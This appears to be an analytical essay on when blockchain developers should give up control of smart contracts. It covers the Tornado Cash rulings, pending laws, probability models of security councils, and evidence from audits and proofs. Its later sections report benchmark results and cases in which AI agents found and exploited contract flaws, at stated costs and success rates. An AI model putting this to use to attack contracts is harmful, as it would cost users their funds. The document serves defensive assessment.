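Almeida, Vitale and four other users sued the Treasury, and on November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled in their favour. The law behind the sanctions lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owning something requires some power over it. After the ceremony, nobody could change the pools, remove them or keep anyone out of them, so he concluded that they were not property.

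The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner, who can unplug it. The Treasury also argued that the pools were services, but Willett considered them tools that people used to provide a service. The government later removed the sanctions, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

The renunciation decided the case, but the ruling covered only the immutable contracts. Willett noted that the developers could still disconnect contracts that remained changeable. He left open whether Tornado Cash was an organisation the government could sanction, and suggested that Congress might update the 1977 law.

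### The developers in court

Giving up the keys helped the developers themselves much less. In May 2024 the Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He had argued that users were responsible for any abuse and that he could not prevent it because of how the technology worked. The court answered that if he had wanted the ability to act against abuse, he should have built it in. DL News quotes the judge telling him that the contracts' characteristics were "the conscious choices of you as developers". The court also criticised him for simply telling theft victims and investigators that he could not help them.

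Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, objects that the court treated the code as the criminal. In *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, the DeFi Education Fund's account of a 2026 panel discussion, she compares this to blaming a carmaker because someone used its car for a getaway. She also asks whether a developer who can't change the code should be responsible forever for what strangers do with it. The carmaker comparison is limited, since few carmakers design cars mainly for evading pursuit, and the court found that Tornado Cash combined maximum anonymity with almost no means of investigation. Her question about lasting responsibility is harder to answer, because people kept using the pools after Pertsev went to prison. He left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. At the time of the panel, the court had not set a hearing date, and the moderator hoped for one in 2027.

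US prosecutors charged Storm in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. He asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the case, arguing in part that prosecutors had not alleged that Tornado Cash controlled users' funds, but she refused. According to Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement*, the licensing charge in her view requires some role in transferring funds, but not control of them.

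Coin Center, an advocacy group that had filed a brief supporting Storm, argues in *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* that Failla should have interpreted the Treasury's regulations rather than the statute. In its view, the statute only empowers the Treasury to create obligations, so the regulations determine who needs a licence. Coin Center also says that Treasury guidance from 2019 had led many developers to think that control over customers' funds decided whether they needed one. Failla gave her reasons in a conference call and said she didn't plan to publish a full written ruling, which limits their use as guidance for others.

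On August 6, 2025, after a four-week trial, a jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison. According to Willkie, the jurors could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. That left prosecutors free to retry him on both.

Much of the evidence concerned what Storm did after the ceremony. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* describes how he and his partners paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and took more than $12 million in profits. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that his lawyers pointed to the developers' attempts to block users by location. These attempts may have shown good faith, but they also suggest the developers still had some influence over who used the service.

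Giving up control therefore protected the code from sanctions but not its developers from prosecution. None of these cases involved a developer who gave up every control, stopped work and earned nothing more. Such a developer would probably have a better defence in the United States, where prosecutors relied on Storm's continuing business. The Dutch court also stressed that Pertsev kept developing the system until his arrest, but its criticism of the design would apply even to someone who had left on the first day. Neither criminal court adopted a rule that giving up control ends a developer's liability.

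### Legal rewards for having no control

The law can still give developers a reason to give up control. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that the Fifth Circuit's reasoning distinguishes truly immutable contracts from those behind a proxy. A developer who wants its code beyond the reach of sanctions therefore has a motive to destroy the upgrade key, even if the code is not ready. The developer gets the legal benefit, but users are left with any flaws, which nobody can then repair. A useful test is whether the developer would give up the same control at the same time if the law treated both kinds of contract alike.

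By contrast, an EU rule requires that some smart contracts can be stopped. Article 36 of the Data Act covers smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. According to the text in DATUREX's *Essential requirements regarding smart contracts for executing data sharing agreements*, it binds those who sell applications using such contracts or, if there is no seller, those who deploy them for others as part of their business. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the requirements, which include access controls, records of past transactions and a mechanism for safe termination or interruption. The rule wouldn't apply to a mixer or a token exchange unless it also carried out a data-sharing agreement.

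In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 without replacing it, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Bird & Bird describe the aim as resolving legal uncertainty. The package consists of two laws, one on AI and one on data, privacy and cybersecurity (Clifford Chance, 2025). The AI law entered into force in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month, but the proposal to delete Article 36 is part of the other law. That law was still a compromise text under negotiation when Greenberg Traurig reviewed it in July 2026, so Article 36 remained in force.

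In the United States, several proposals would apply lighter rules to developers who lack control over their systems. A Senate bill, the *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026*, concerns "non-controlling" developers. Stand With Crypto, an industry campaign, says the bill would exempt developers from money transmitter rules if they have no unilateral control over users' assets and can't move them independently. On that reading, a developer could keep the power to pause the system and still qualify, as long as that power couldn't be used to redirect anyone's money. A developer with an upgrade key might not qualify, because the key could be used to install code that moves the money. Sharing the key among several people might mean that none of them has unilateral control, so the exact definition of "non-controlling" would determine which controls developers had a reason to give up.

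The Clarity Act, a much larger bill on digital assets, would also protect non-controlling developers. The House passed its version by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, according to Galaxy, an investment firm. The Senate Banking Committee approved another version by 15 to 9 in May 2026, according to The Rage.

The committee also amended a section on people who operate "non-decentralized" trading systems. Coin Center explains that the amendment removed an explicit exemption for non-controlling developers but kept the distinction between decentralised systems and others. Catenaa, a news site, reports a further compromise under which prosecutors could still charge developers who intentionally helped move criminal funds. NYDIG, another investment firm, says law enforcement is divided over the protections and the line between neutral software development and financial business remains unsettled.

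The Senate text released on July 22, 2026 still included the developer protections, according to The Block's *Senate releases latest version of Clarity Act including software developer protections* (2026). Later that summer, the law firm Steptoe saw only a limited path to passage in September and warned that the delays might push the bill past its window. A developer who destroys a key hoping to qualify for the exemption can't recover it if Congress drops the bill or changes the definition.

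## Calculating when human control adds more risk than it removes

A key holder can rescue users from a flaw in the code, but can also rob them. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) compares these two dangers using a small model of a rollup. A rollup's code includes a proof system, which checks the rollup's results before Ethereum releases money based on them. If the proof system accepts a false result, a thief may be able to withdraw everything. A security council may have the power to overrule the proof system.

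Buterin's model compares three arrangements to find which is least likely to fail, given how far one trusts the code. Under full control, any four members of a seven-member council can overrule the code. Under a limited override, six of eight members have to agree. In the third arrangement, the code decides alone. Rollup developers call these stages 0, 1 and 2, although the formal definitions include further requirements.

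### The three formulas

Buterin assumes that each council member has a 10% chance of being "broken", independently of the others. A broken member signs what is false and refuses to sign what is true. A member who has only lost a key can't sign anything false, so this assumption makes the council look somewhat worse than it is. Buterin doesn't say what period the 10% covers, but p, the chance that the code fails, has to cover the same period.

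Full control fails if at least four of the seven members are broken. There are 35 ways to pick four members out of seven, so the chance that exactly four are broken is 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or about 0.255%. Adding the much smaller chances of five, six or seven broken members brings the total to 0.2728%. The quality of the code doesn't affect this total, because a majority can overrule the code.

A limited override can fail in two ways:

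- The code fails and at least three of the eight members are broken. The others can't collect six signatures, so nobody corrects the mistake. The chance of three or more broken members is 3.81%, which adds 0.0381p to the risk.
- At least six members are broken. They can force through a false result even if the code is sound. The chance of this is 0.00234%.

The total is 0.0381p + 0.0000234. (This double-counts the case where six members and the code all fail, but that case is too rare to matter.) Code alone fails with probability p.

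| Chance that the code fails (p) | Full control fails | Limited override fails | Code alone fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% |

The best choice changes where two formulas give the same risk. The limited override and full control are equally risky when 0.0381p + 0.0000234 = 0.002728, or when p is about 7.1%. Below that, the limited override is safer. Code alone and the limited override are equally risky when p = 0.0381p + 0.0000234, or when p is about 0.0024%. To justify removing this council, a developer would have to believe that the code has less than one chance in 41,000 of failing. At p = 1%, removing the council makes failure about 25 times as likely.

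*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) explains that requiring more signatures makes theft harder but also makes it likelier that the rightful holders can't collect enough of them. With p at 1%, the risk is lowest, at 0.040%, when six of Buterin's eight members must sign. It rises to 0.048% with five signatures and 0.19% with seven. With weaker code, five is better than six. A threshold of five is also safer than giving the seven-member council full control, unless the code's chance of failing reaches 46%. A developer with weak code can therefore lower the threshold and still leave the code in control most of the time.

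Buterin thinks full control is almost never justified. The main objection he hears is that six of the eight members may not sign quickly enough in an emergency. He suggests letting any single member delay withdrawals for one or two weeks to give the others time to act. His assumptions imply a 57% chance that at least one member is broken, so a developer who grants this power should expect someone to misuse it. Such misuse may be acceptable because a lone member can only make users wait.

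### When the whole council fails at once

The 0.0024% figure holds only if the members fail independently. Like the signers of any multisig, they could collude or all rely on the same corrupted software. Buterin lists such common failures as a weakness of his model. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) uses the same kind of sum to calculate an upper limit on the chance that an attacker collects enough signatures, and warns that the limit doesn't cover shared sources or deceived honest signers.

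A simple extension adds a chance c that the whole council goes wrong together. If it doesn't, the members fail independently as before. The limited override then fails with probability

c + (1 − c) × (0.0381p + 0.0000234).

If c is 1%, code alone is safer when p is below about 1.04%, a threshold some 400 times higher than before. At p = 1%, the limited override fails 1.04% of the time and code alone fails 1% of the time, so the code is very slightly safer without the council.

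| Chance that the whole council fails together (c) | Code alone is safer if p is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0024% |
| 0.01% | 0.013% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.04% |
| 5% | 5.2% |

Once c reaches about 0.1%, the rest of the formula hardly affects the result, so the developer can just compare the chance that the code fails with the chance that the whole council goes wrong at once.

Appointing more members doesn't solve the problem. *SoK* (2026), a paper on the economic infrastructure for AI agents, shows that when committee members have the same error rate and their errors are correlated, the committee's size can't by itself guarantee an error rate below the members' error rate multiplied by the correlation. With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1, that minimum is 1%, the value of c used above. In the committee that the paper constructs to prove this, all the members fail together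 1% of the time, regardless of how many there are.

It also matters how the council fails. If all eight members are unreachable, the code keeps running without them, and users are no worse off than if the council had never existed, so the chance of this doesn't change the 0.0024% threshold. Only the chance that members jointly approve something harmful counts in favour of removing them. A developer estimating c should therefore worry much more about things that could lead members to approve the same harmful action, such as a shared signing tool, than about things that could make them all unreachable, such as a shared holiday.

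If c is the same for both councils, it doesn't affect the choice between full control and a limited override, and the threshold stays at 7.1%. Buterin says that common failures make the limited override more attractive than his chart shows. This is true if the limited council is harder to corrupt as a group. Requiring at least three of its eight members to come from outside the main organisation is meant to make it so, because the insiders then can't reach six signatures alone.

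Past experience helps little in measuring c. Suppose a council has operated for five years and nobody has taken it over. Even if the risk of a takeover were 45% a year, the council would have a one in twenty chance of such a clean record. To rule out a yearly risk above 1% with the same confidence, researchers would need about 300 years of clean records. They could get these by pooling 30 councils over ten years, but if the councils all used the same signing software, their records wouldn't be independent. A developer can investigate what the signers share, but turning the findings into a probability takes judgement.

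Developers can make the code less likely to fail by adding redundancy. Buterin favours combining several independent proof systems, with the council breaking ties. If two systems each have a 1% chance of failing, both fail only 0.01% of the time. Exactly one fails in about 2% of cases, and the council must then choose between the two answers. If it takes three or more broken members to prevent the right choice, the overall risk is about 0.085%, less than a tenth of the risk with one system alone. This again assumes that the two systems fail independently.

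### The value of waiting

Buterin's model compares the arrangements over a single period. But a developer with a key can also keep it for now and decide next year, when it will know more, whether to give it up. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value".

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for projects that damage the environment, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming or preserve it. It knows roughly what crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, which it expects to learn later. If it preserves the forest today, it can still choose either option later, but clearing is permanent. Comparing average costs and benefits as if the government had to make a final choice today therefore makes clearing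 look better than it is.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that waits a year before building a factory can see whether prices have fallen and, if so, avoid wasting its money.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes option value in both settings in the form

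E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

A and B are the values of the two actions, and E is the average over everything that might be true. The first term is the value the decision-maker can expect if it learns the facts before choosing. The second is the value it can expect if it chooses now, using current averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can always make the same choice as before. Waiting may still be a bad idea if the delay loses more value than the knowledge adds.

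The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that keeping an option open has no value if there is nothing to learn, and that waiting can itself cause irreversible harm. Its example is climate policy, where warming continues while governments gather evidence. A developer who keeps an admin key faces a similar risk, because a thief could steal the key while the developer is still looking for flaws.

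Economists have argued about how far the result extends beyond all-or-nothing choices. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defend it for choices of degree too, except in two cases they consider unusual. Destroying a key is all or nothing, so the original result applies to it directly. The dispute matters more for choices of degree, such as how long to make a timelock.

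### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A contract holds money worth 100 and has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the developer has given up control, the flaw will eventually cost users all 100. While the developer keeps its key, there is a 3% chance each year that a thief steals it and takes everything, so keeping the key costs an expected 3 a year. A year of searching has a 60% chance of finding the flaw, if there is one, and the developer can repair whatever it finds.

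If the developer gives up control now, a 10% chance of a remaining flaw, with a loss of 100 if there is one, gives an expected loss of 10. Waiting a year lowers that chance to 4%, for an expected loss of 4. The key risk during that year adds 3, for a total of 7.

| Years of waiting | Key risk | Remaining flaw | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
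| 3 | 9 | 0.64 | 9.64 |

The developer should wait one year and then give up the key. Keeping it for a second year would reduce expected losses from the flaw by 2.4 but add 3 in expected losses from the key.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two meanings of option value. The environmental version is what learning is worth to someone who waits. In the example this is 6, because a year of waiting without any search would bring a loss of 13 instead of 7. Dixit and Pindyck's version is the net gain from being able to wait, which is 3 (10 minus 7). A developer who cites the first figure as a reason to keep a key leaves out the loss from keeping it.

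The stopping rule is to keep control for another year only if the search is expected to prevent more loss than the key will add. In symbols, the developer waits if

f × s × L > k,

where f is the current chance of a flaw, s the chance that a year's search would find it, L the loss if nobody can repair it and k the yearly cost of the key risk. With the numbers above, the developer should wait while f is above 3 ÷ (0.6 × 100), or 5%. It starts at 10%. If the first year's search finds nothing, f falls to about 4.3%, which is low enough to stop. (The 4% in the table averages in the cases where the developer found and repaired the flaw.)

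The remaining 4.3% risk from the flaw is still greater than the 3% yearly risk from the key, so a comparison over one year would favour keeping control. But the risk from the key recurs every year, while the flaw can cause its loss only once, and another year of searching would remove only part of the flaw's remaining risk.

Small changes can alter the answer. If the developer narrowed the key's powers and cut the yearly risk from 3 to 1, the best plan would be to wait two years, so safer control is a reason to keep it longer. If a year's search had only a 30% chance of finding the flaw, the expected loss would be 10 whether the developer waited a year or gave up the key at once. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates of costs and benefits right. A developer could likewise gain more from a better estimate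 of f or k than from a more elaborate formula.

The example simplifies the decision by assuming that there is at most one flaw, that repairs always work and have no downsides, and that nobody exploits the flaw during the search. In practice, finding one serious flaw often means there are others, so a developer who finds one should probably raise its estimate of f before deciding whether to stop. The example also ignores how users benefit when a developer renounces control early, such as by getting a promise they can rely on. Delaying these benefits would be another disadvantage of waiting.

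The amount held in the contract may also grow. A thief this year can take only the money that is there now, but a flaw that remains after renunciation could cost users whatever the contract holds years later. If deposits are rising quickly, L should be larger relative to k, and the developer should wait longer before renouncing control.

Finally, the rule covers only the next year. This works when each year's search prevents less loss than the one before. A developer who expects much better testing tools in two years may be right to wait, even if doing so causes more loss than it prevents in the first year.

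### Outsiders, attackers and the unknown p

Both calculations count only harm to the system's users. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* likewise counts private losses but not losses to society. But some systems mainly endanger other people. For example, the theft victims whose money passed through Tornado Cash had no deposits in its pools, and searching for flaws in the system would not have helped them.

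The stopping rule can include outsiders if someone can estimate their losses. Suppose the developer could prevent losses to outsiders of 2 a year by keeping control. The net loss from keeping the key would fall from 3 to 1 a year, and the developer should wait two years instead of one before giving it up. If it could prevent more than 3 a year, it should never give up the key, however good the code became. A developer that omits outsiders from its calculation may therefore give up a key it should have kept permanently.

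Attackers also get better at finding flaws, so an estimate based on their current ability can understate the risk of renouncing control now. The example assumes that someone will eventually exploit any flaw that remains. If the developer instead assumes that attackers will find only half of these flaws, the expected loss from renouncing now drops from 10 to 5, the same as from waiting a year, and the reason to wait disappears. But if attackers later get tools that find nearly every flaw, the developer will have given up its key based on an estimate that no longer holds. The developer can use better tools to search for flaws too, but they help only while it can still make repairs.

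The largest gap is that Buterin gives no way to measure p, though he wants rating sites to show how mature a proof system is and whether anyone has audited it. He also warns against rushing to remove the council, especially if this takes work away from improving the code. L2BEAT, one of these rating sites, reprints his chart but calls the probabilities subjective. Its *The Stages Framework* (2025) explains that the stages measure decentralisation rather than security, and that a team could easily launch a very unsafe rollup that qualifies for the highest stage.

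Audits, tests and time in use may narrow p to a range, which is sometimes enough to decide. If c is 1% and p is between 2% and 5%, the limited override is the safest of the three arrangements across that range. If p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the developer can't use the calculation to decide whether to remove the council. It needs better evidence about the code, and it can keep the override while it gathers that evidence.

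## Gathering evidence that code can be left without repair

A developer can't repair flaws it finds after giving up control, so it first needs to know how likely the code is to contain flaws it has missed. Evidence comes from audits, machine-checked proofs, bug bounties, duplicate implementations and time in use. None of these measures the chance of failure directly, and AI tools that search for flaws have made some of the older evidence less convincing.

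### Audits

In an audit, outside specialists read one version of the code and report the flaws they find. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compared 23,818 findings from 22 audit firms with 218 attacks between January 2022 and March 2026. Of those attacks, 105 (48%) hit projects that had at least one public audit.

Nobody has counted the audited projects that escaped attack, so the 48% figure doesn't show that audits fail. Many attackers also bypassed the audited code. Beyer, who works at an audit firm, examined the twelve largest losses at audited projects and attributes nine to causes that audits don't normally cover, such as stolen keys. In the other three, the flawed code was newer than the audit, outside its scope or on a path that the auditors had not fully explored.

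Stolen keys, phishing, compromised suppliers and hijacked votes caused about half of the losses in Beyer's data. A developer that destroys its admin key removes some of these dangers, and much of the remaining risk comes from flaws that auditors look for. An audit is therefore more useful evidence for a contract about to become immutable than for one with many key holders.

An audit covers only the code that the auditors read. In 2026 attackers broke two systems that used zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. According to zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, the developers had not properly completed a one-time set-up step that audits usually leave out. In one case, the attackers were friendly hackers who rescued about $1.5 million. A developer should have someone check the launch settings and confirm that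 the deployed code is the version that the auditors read.

Two independent audits of the same version allow a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds ten serious flaws, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the flaws on the first team's list, so it probably found about 40% of all the serious flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Together the teams found 14, so about six remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which makes their lists overlap more. A developer with these results should repair the 14 flaws and order another audit before it considers giving up control.

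### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that code has a certain property for every possible input. A computer checks each step of the proof. Somebody first has to write the property in a specification, and the proof covers only what the specification includes.

Code can meet its specification and still be exploitable if the specification omits an important property. In a token contract described in a December 2025 study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, the developers left out the keyword that would have made the function for calculating a holder's rewards read-only, so every call credited the caller with extra tokens. Someone could have correctly proved that no holder can spend more tokens than the contract has recorded for them, and an attacker could still have created new tokens and sold them.

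Proofs also depend on assumptions about the outside world. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, imagines a program that provably does no harm if its data is safe, and that downloads the data from trusted websites. If someone takes over one of those websites, the theorem remains true, but the program may now do harm. A typical assumption for a smart contract is that a price feed is accurate. The proof may also concern a simplified model that differs from the deployed code, so zkSecurity recommends that separate reviewers look for faults in the specification, the assumptions and the match between model and code.

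Unlike the other kinds of evidence, a proof doesn't get weaker as attackers improve. If nobody can change the code, the proof holds for as long as the contract runs, provided its assumptions remain true. A developer that can't verify everything could start with the properties that protect users' money, such as the contract always holding enough to pay every depositor and depositors always being able to withdraw.

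### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw. If nobody claims it, the code may be sound, or few capable people may have looked. A dishonest person who finds a flaw may also gain more by exploiting it than by reporting it. If a contract holds $50 million and the top reward is $50,000, a lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody willing to steal has found a flaw.

According to zkSecurity, AI-generated reports are flooding bounty programmes, and closing a programme because of them is becoming normal. Closure also shuts out people who have found real flaws. A developer that cites its bounty as evidence should disclose how many reports are still unassessed, since one of them could describe a serious flaw.

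Someone who finds a flaw also needs a way to report it. Xiao and colleagues discovered a flaw in a service for launching tokens but found no way to contact its developer. Four days later, an attacker used the same flaw to take about $1,000. Once a developer has given up control, it can respond to a report only by warning users to leave, and a public warning also alerts thieves.

### Duplicate implementations

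Two teams can independently write the same system from one specification, then run both versions on the same inputs. If the results differ, at least one version is wrong. This can reveal mistakes that neither team would have noticed in its own code.

If two versions of a program each have a 1% chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If a tenth of each version's risk comes from an error in their shared specification, that chance rises to at least 0.1%. An error in a shared library has the same effect. The developer should find out what the two teams had in common, including any AI model that wrote code for both.

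If a security council settles disagreements between two versions, a developer that removes the council has to program a response to those disagreements in advance. If the system stops whenever the versions differ, an otherwise harmless bug in one of them could lock up everyone's money forever.

### Time in use

Developers often point out that a contract has held money for years without being robbed. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to turn a record like this into an upper limit on the yearly risk of failure. If a system has a chance p of failing each year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3 ÷ n, so ten years without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a yearly risk above about 30%.

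Under the extended version of Buterin's model, removing a security council requires much lower risks than this. If the model's period is one year, the rule of three gives these results:

| Chance that the whole council fails together | Code alone is safer if its yearly risk is below | Clean years needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2% | About 60 |
| 1% | 1.04% | About 290 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | About 2,700 |
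| 0 | 0.0024% | About 125,000 |

Ethereum has existed only since 2015. Even if a contract had been running since then, its record alone would justify removing a council only if the council had about a one in four chance of going wrong each year.

The rule gives an upper limit, and the real risk may be far lower. A developer with good proofs and clean audits can reasonably believe the risk is lower, but that belief then depends on the proofs and audits. Copies of a contract don't add independent years to its record, because they all contain the same flaws. Years in which the contract held little money shouldn't count for much either. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount an attacker could take depended mainly on how much the contract held, and that the complexity of the code made no clear difference. A contract that held $10,000 for three years and $50 million for one has about one year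 of relevant history.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year. A contract may have a clean record because attackers failed or because none tried. Beyer cites a 2021 study in which Perez and Livshits found that attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable. Some of the flags were probably false alarms, but a contract can evidently run for years with a flaw that nobody has exploited. A flaw in Balancer, a token exchange, survived four years of audits before someone exploited it in November 2025.

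### Four years of a hidden flaw in Zcash

The cryptocurrency Zcash has a payment pool called Orchard, opened in May 2022, that hides who pays whom and how much. Each payment therefore includes a zero-knowledge proof that it satisfies a set of equations, called a circuit. One part of the circuit had too few constraints, so a payer could put false numbers into a multiplication, still pass the check, and create unlimited counterfeit coins.

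*The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes how Taylor Hornby found the flaw. Shielded Labs, a non-profit that funds work on Zcash, hired him in April 2026 to search for weaknesses with the help of AI. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on May 28, and Hornby found the flaw the next day while using the model to review the Orchard circuit. He then wrote a working exploit with the model's help and ran it on a private test network. Zcash's developers repaired the flaw through an emergency upgrade within days. No one has confirmed a theft, but according to BlockSec (2026) the currency lost over 40% of its value.

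Many leading cryptographers had examined Orchard and missed the flaw. Hornby had been looking since April, and the timing of his discovery suggests that the new AI model helped, though his expertise and the tools he had built himself also contributed.

Someone may have exploited Orchard's flaw undetected during those four years. Because the pool hides amounts, nobody can prove cryptographically that this didn't happen. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely, since few people could have found the flaw, but they don't want users to rely on their opinion. Shielded Labs has proposed another upgrade that would let anyone check the supply of coins, according to The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply*. It has also started a project to formally verify the circuit.

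Both the repair and the proposed check require the ability to change the network. If Zcash had been impossible to upgrade, its developers could only have told people to leave the network.

### How well AI agents find flaws

Xiao and colleagues tested this in a project with Anthropic and the research programme MATS. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, an AI agent received the source code and a private copy of the blockchain from before the theft. It had 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program that exploited it. An attempt succeeded if the agent gained at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. Given eight attempts per contract, the ten AI models in the study exploited 207 of the 405 contracts between them.

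The models might have read about some of these thefts during training, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, about 56%, for up to $4.6 million in simulated money. Two contracts account for 92% of that sum, so the success rate is a better measure of the models' ability.

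All of those contracts were known to be vulnerable. In a further test, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examined 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both found two new flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 in all. The profit was tiny, but an attacker could already search thousands of contracts and break even.

Later tests gave mixed results at first. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) announced a test built from 117 serious flaws taken from audit contests. The best agent detected 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected group. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the test and found that at least four of its high-severity flaws could not be exploited in practice. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) then tested agents on 22 real attacks that happened after the models' release. The best agent detected 65% of the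 flaws, but none of the 110 attempts to exploit them succeeded.

That gap closed within months. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 contracts in an updated set, taking $35 million in simulated money. Attackers had exploited these contracts after the model's training data ended. Peng and colleagues used different contracts and stricter conditions, so the results aren't directly comparable, but their finding that agents couldn't complete an attack no longer describes the strongest models.

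*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, covers 541 past attacks but did not include Mythos Preview. The best scores were 37.5% for detecting flaws, 43.7% for exploiting them and 23.4% for repairing them. The top agent spent an average of $2.39 on each exploit. Its repairs stopped the attack in 48% of cases, but in half of those they also broke ordinary transactions. A developer that uses AI to patch a contract just before renouncing control could therefore make a new mistake permanent.

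AI companies have since released stronger models, so a developer should treat all these scores as minimums.

### Attacks on older contracts

More thefts now involve old contracts, as we would expect if AI has made old code easier to search. *Hack3D* (2026), a report by the security firm CertiK on the first half of 2026, counts 204 attacks that exploited flaws in code, a growing share of them in contracts more than a year old. In those six months, attackers exploited 73 contracts that had been in use for at least a year, compared with 45 in all of 2025, CertiK's Natalie Newson told Cointelegraph (*Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now*, 2026). The monthly rate more than tripled. Part of the increase may reflect a growing number of old contracts, and the figures don't show what share of them attackers broke.

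The use of AI in particular thefts is mostly inferred. Newson told Cointelegraph that AI use can be difficult to prove, so she looks for changes in attackers' behaviour. Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken told DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* that his company sees identical attempts on many contracts at once, which could come from AI agents or ordinary scripts. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that TRM Labs, which traces stolen cryptocurrency, thinks the attackers behind two thefts in April 2026, worth almost $600 million, used AI to choose targets and design the attacks.

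Flaws in code still cost less than stolen keys. CertiK attributes $152 million of losses to the 204 code attacks and $445 million to 33 attacks on wallets. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) found that 44 of 67 incidents in the second quarter exploited contract code, but they caused only about 11% of the losses. Haseeb Qureshi, an investor, called the fear of an AI-driven wave of thefts a false alarm because the amount stolen per month had fallen. These figures support the case for renouncing a key that thieves could use to take everything. But developers could often still repair these systems, so the figures provide little evidence of how the same code would do without repair.

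### Searching before attackers do

Developers can use the same AI tools as attackers, and Xiao and colleagues urge them to start. A thousand searches at $1.22 each would cost $1,220, a trivial sum for a contract that holds millions. Developers also know what their code is supposed to do, so they can give an agent better hints than most attackers could. In one EVMbench experiment that Peng and colleagues describe, hints from people raised an agent's exploit score from 65% to 96%.

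A search that finds no flaws is stronger evidence of safety when the tool is better at finding them. Developers can measure this ability by planting known flaws in a private copy of the code and counting how many the tool finds. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If a tool that finds 90% of such flaws finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1.1%. With a tool that finds 45%, it falls only to 5.8%. Planted flaws tend to resemble known ones, so a tool will probably do worse on a new kind of flaw. Running the same model ten times also helps less than ten independent searches would, because the model may miss the same flaw each time.

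Saxe cites the security researcher Halvar Flake, who compared searching for bugs to fishing in a murky lake. If the fish stop biting, the lake may be empty, or the angler may need a net. Hornby got a better tool for finding bugs on May 28 and found one on May 29.

The main weakness in the argument that defenders can search for flaws first is that better tools will keep arriving after the developer can no longer make repairs. Defenders can reduce this disadvantage by waiting for better tools or by proving the code's most important properties, but they can't remove it by searching harder with today's models.

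### What the evidence file should contain

zkSecurity considers a three-year-old audit almost worthless in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed, and expects that live systems will need new audits every few months. The company sells audits, but the Orchard case supports its point. A developer that plans to give up control should therefore put an expiry date on each piece of evidence. The periods below are suggestions, since nobody has tested which ones work best.

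| Evidence | What to record | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed code | The exact version and launch settings, and who checked them | After any change |
| Audits | Two or more independent reports on that version, with their scope and the overlap in their findings | After six months or any change |
| Proofs | The properties, the assumptions and an outside review of both | After any change, or when an assumption stops being true |
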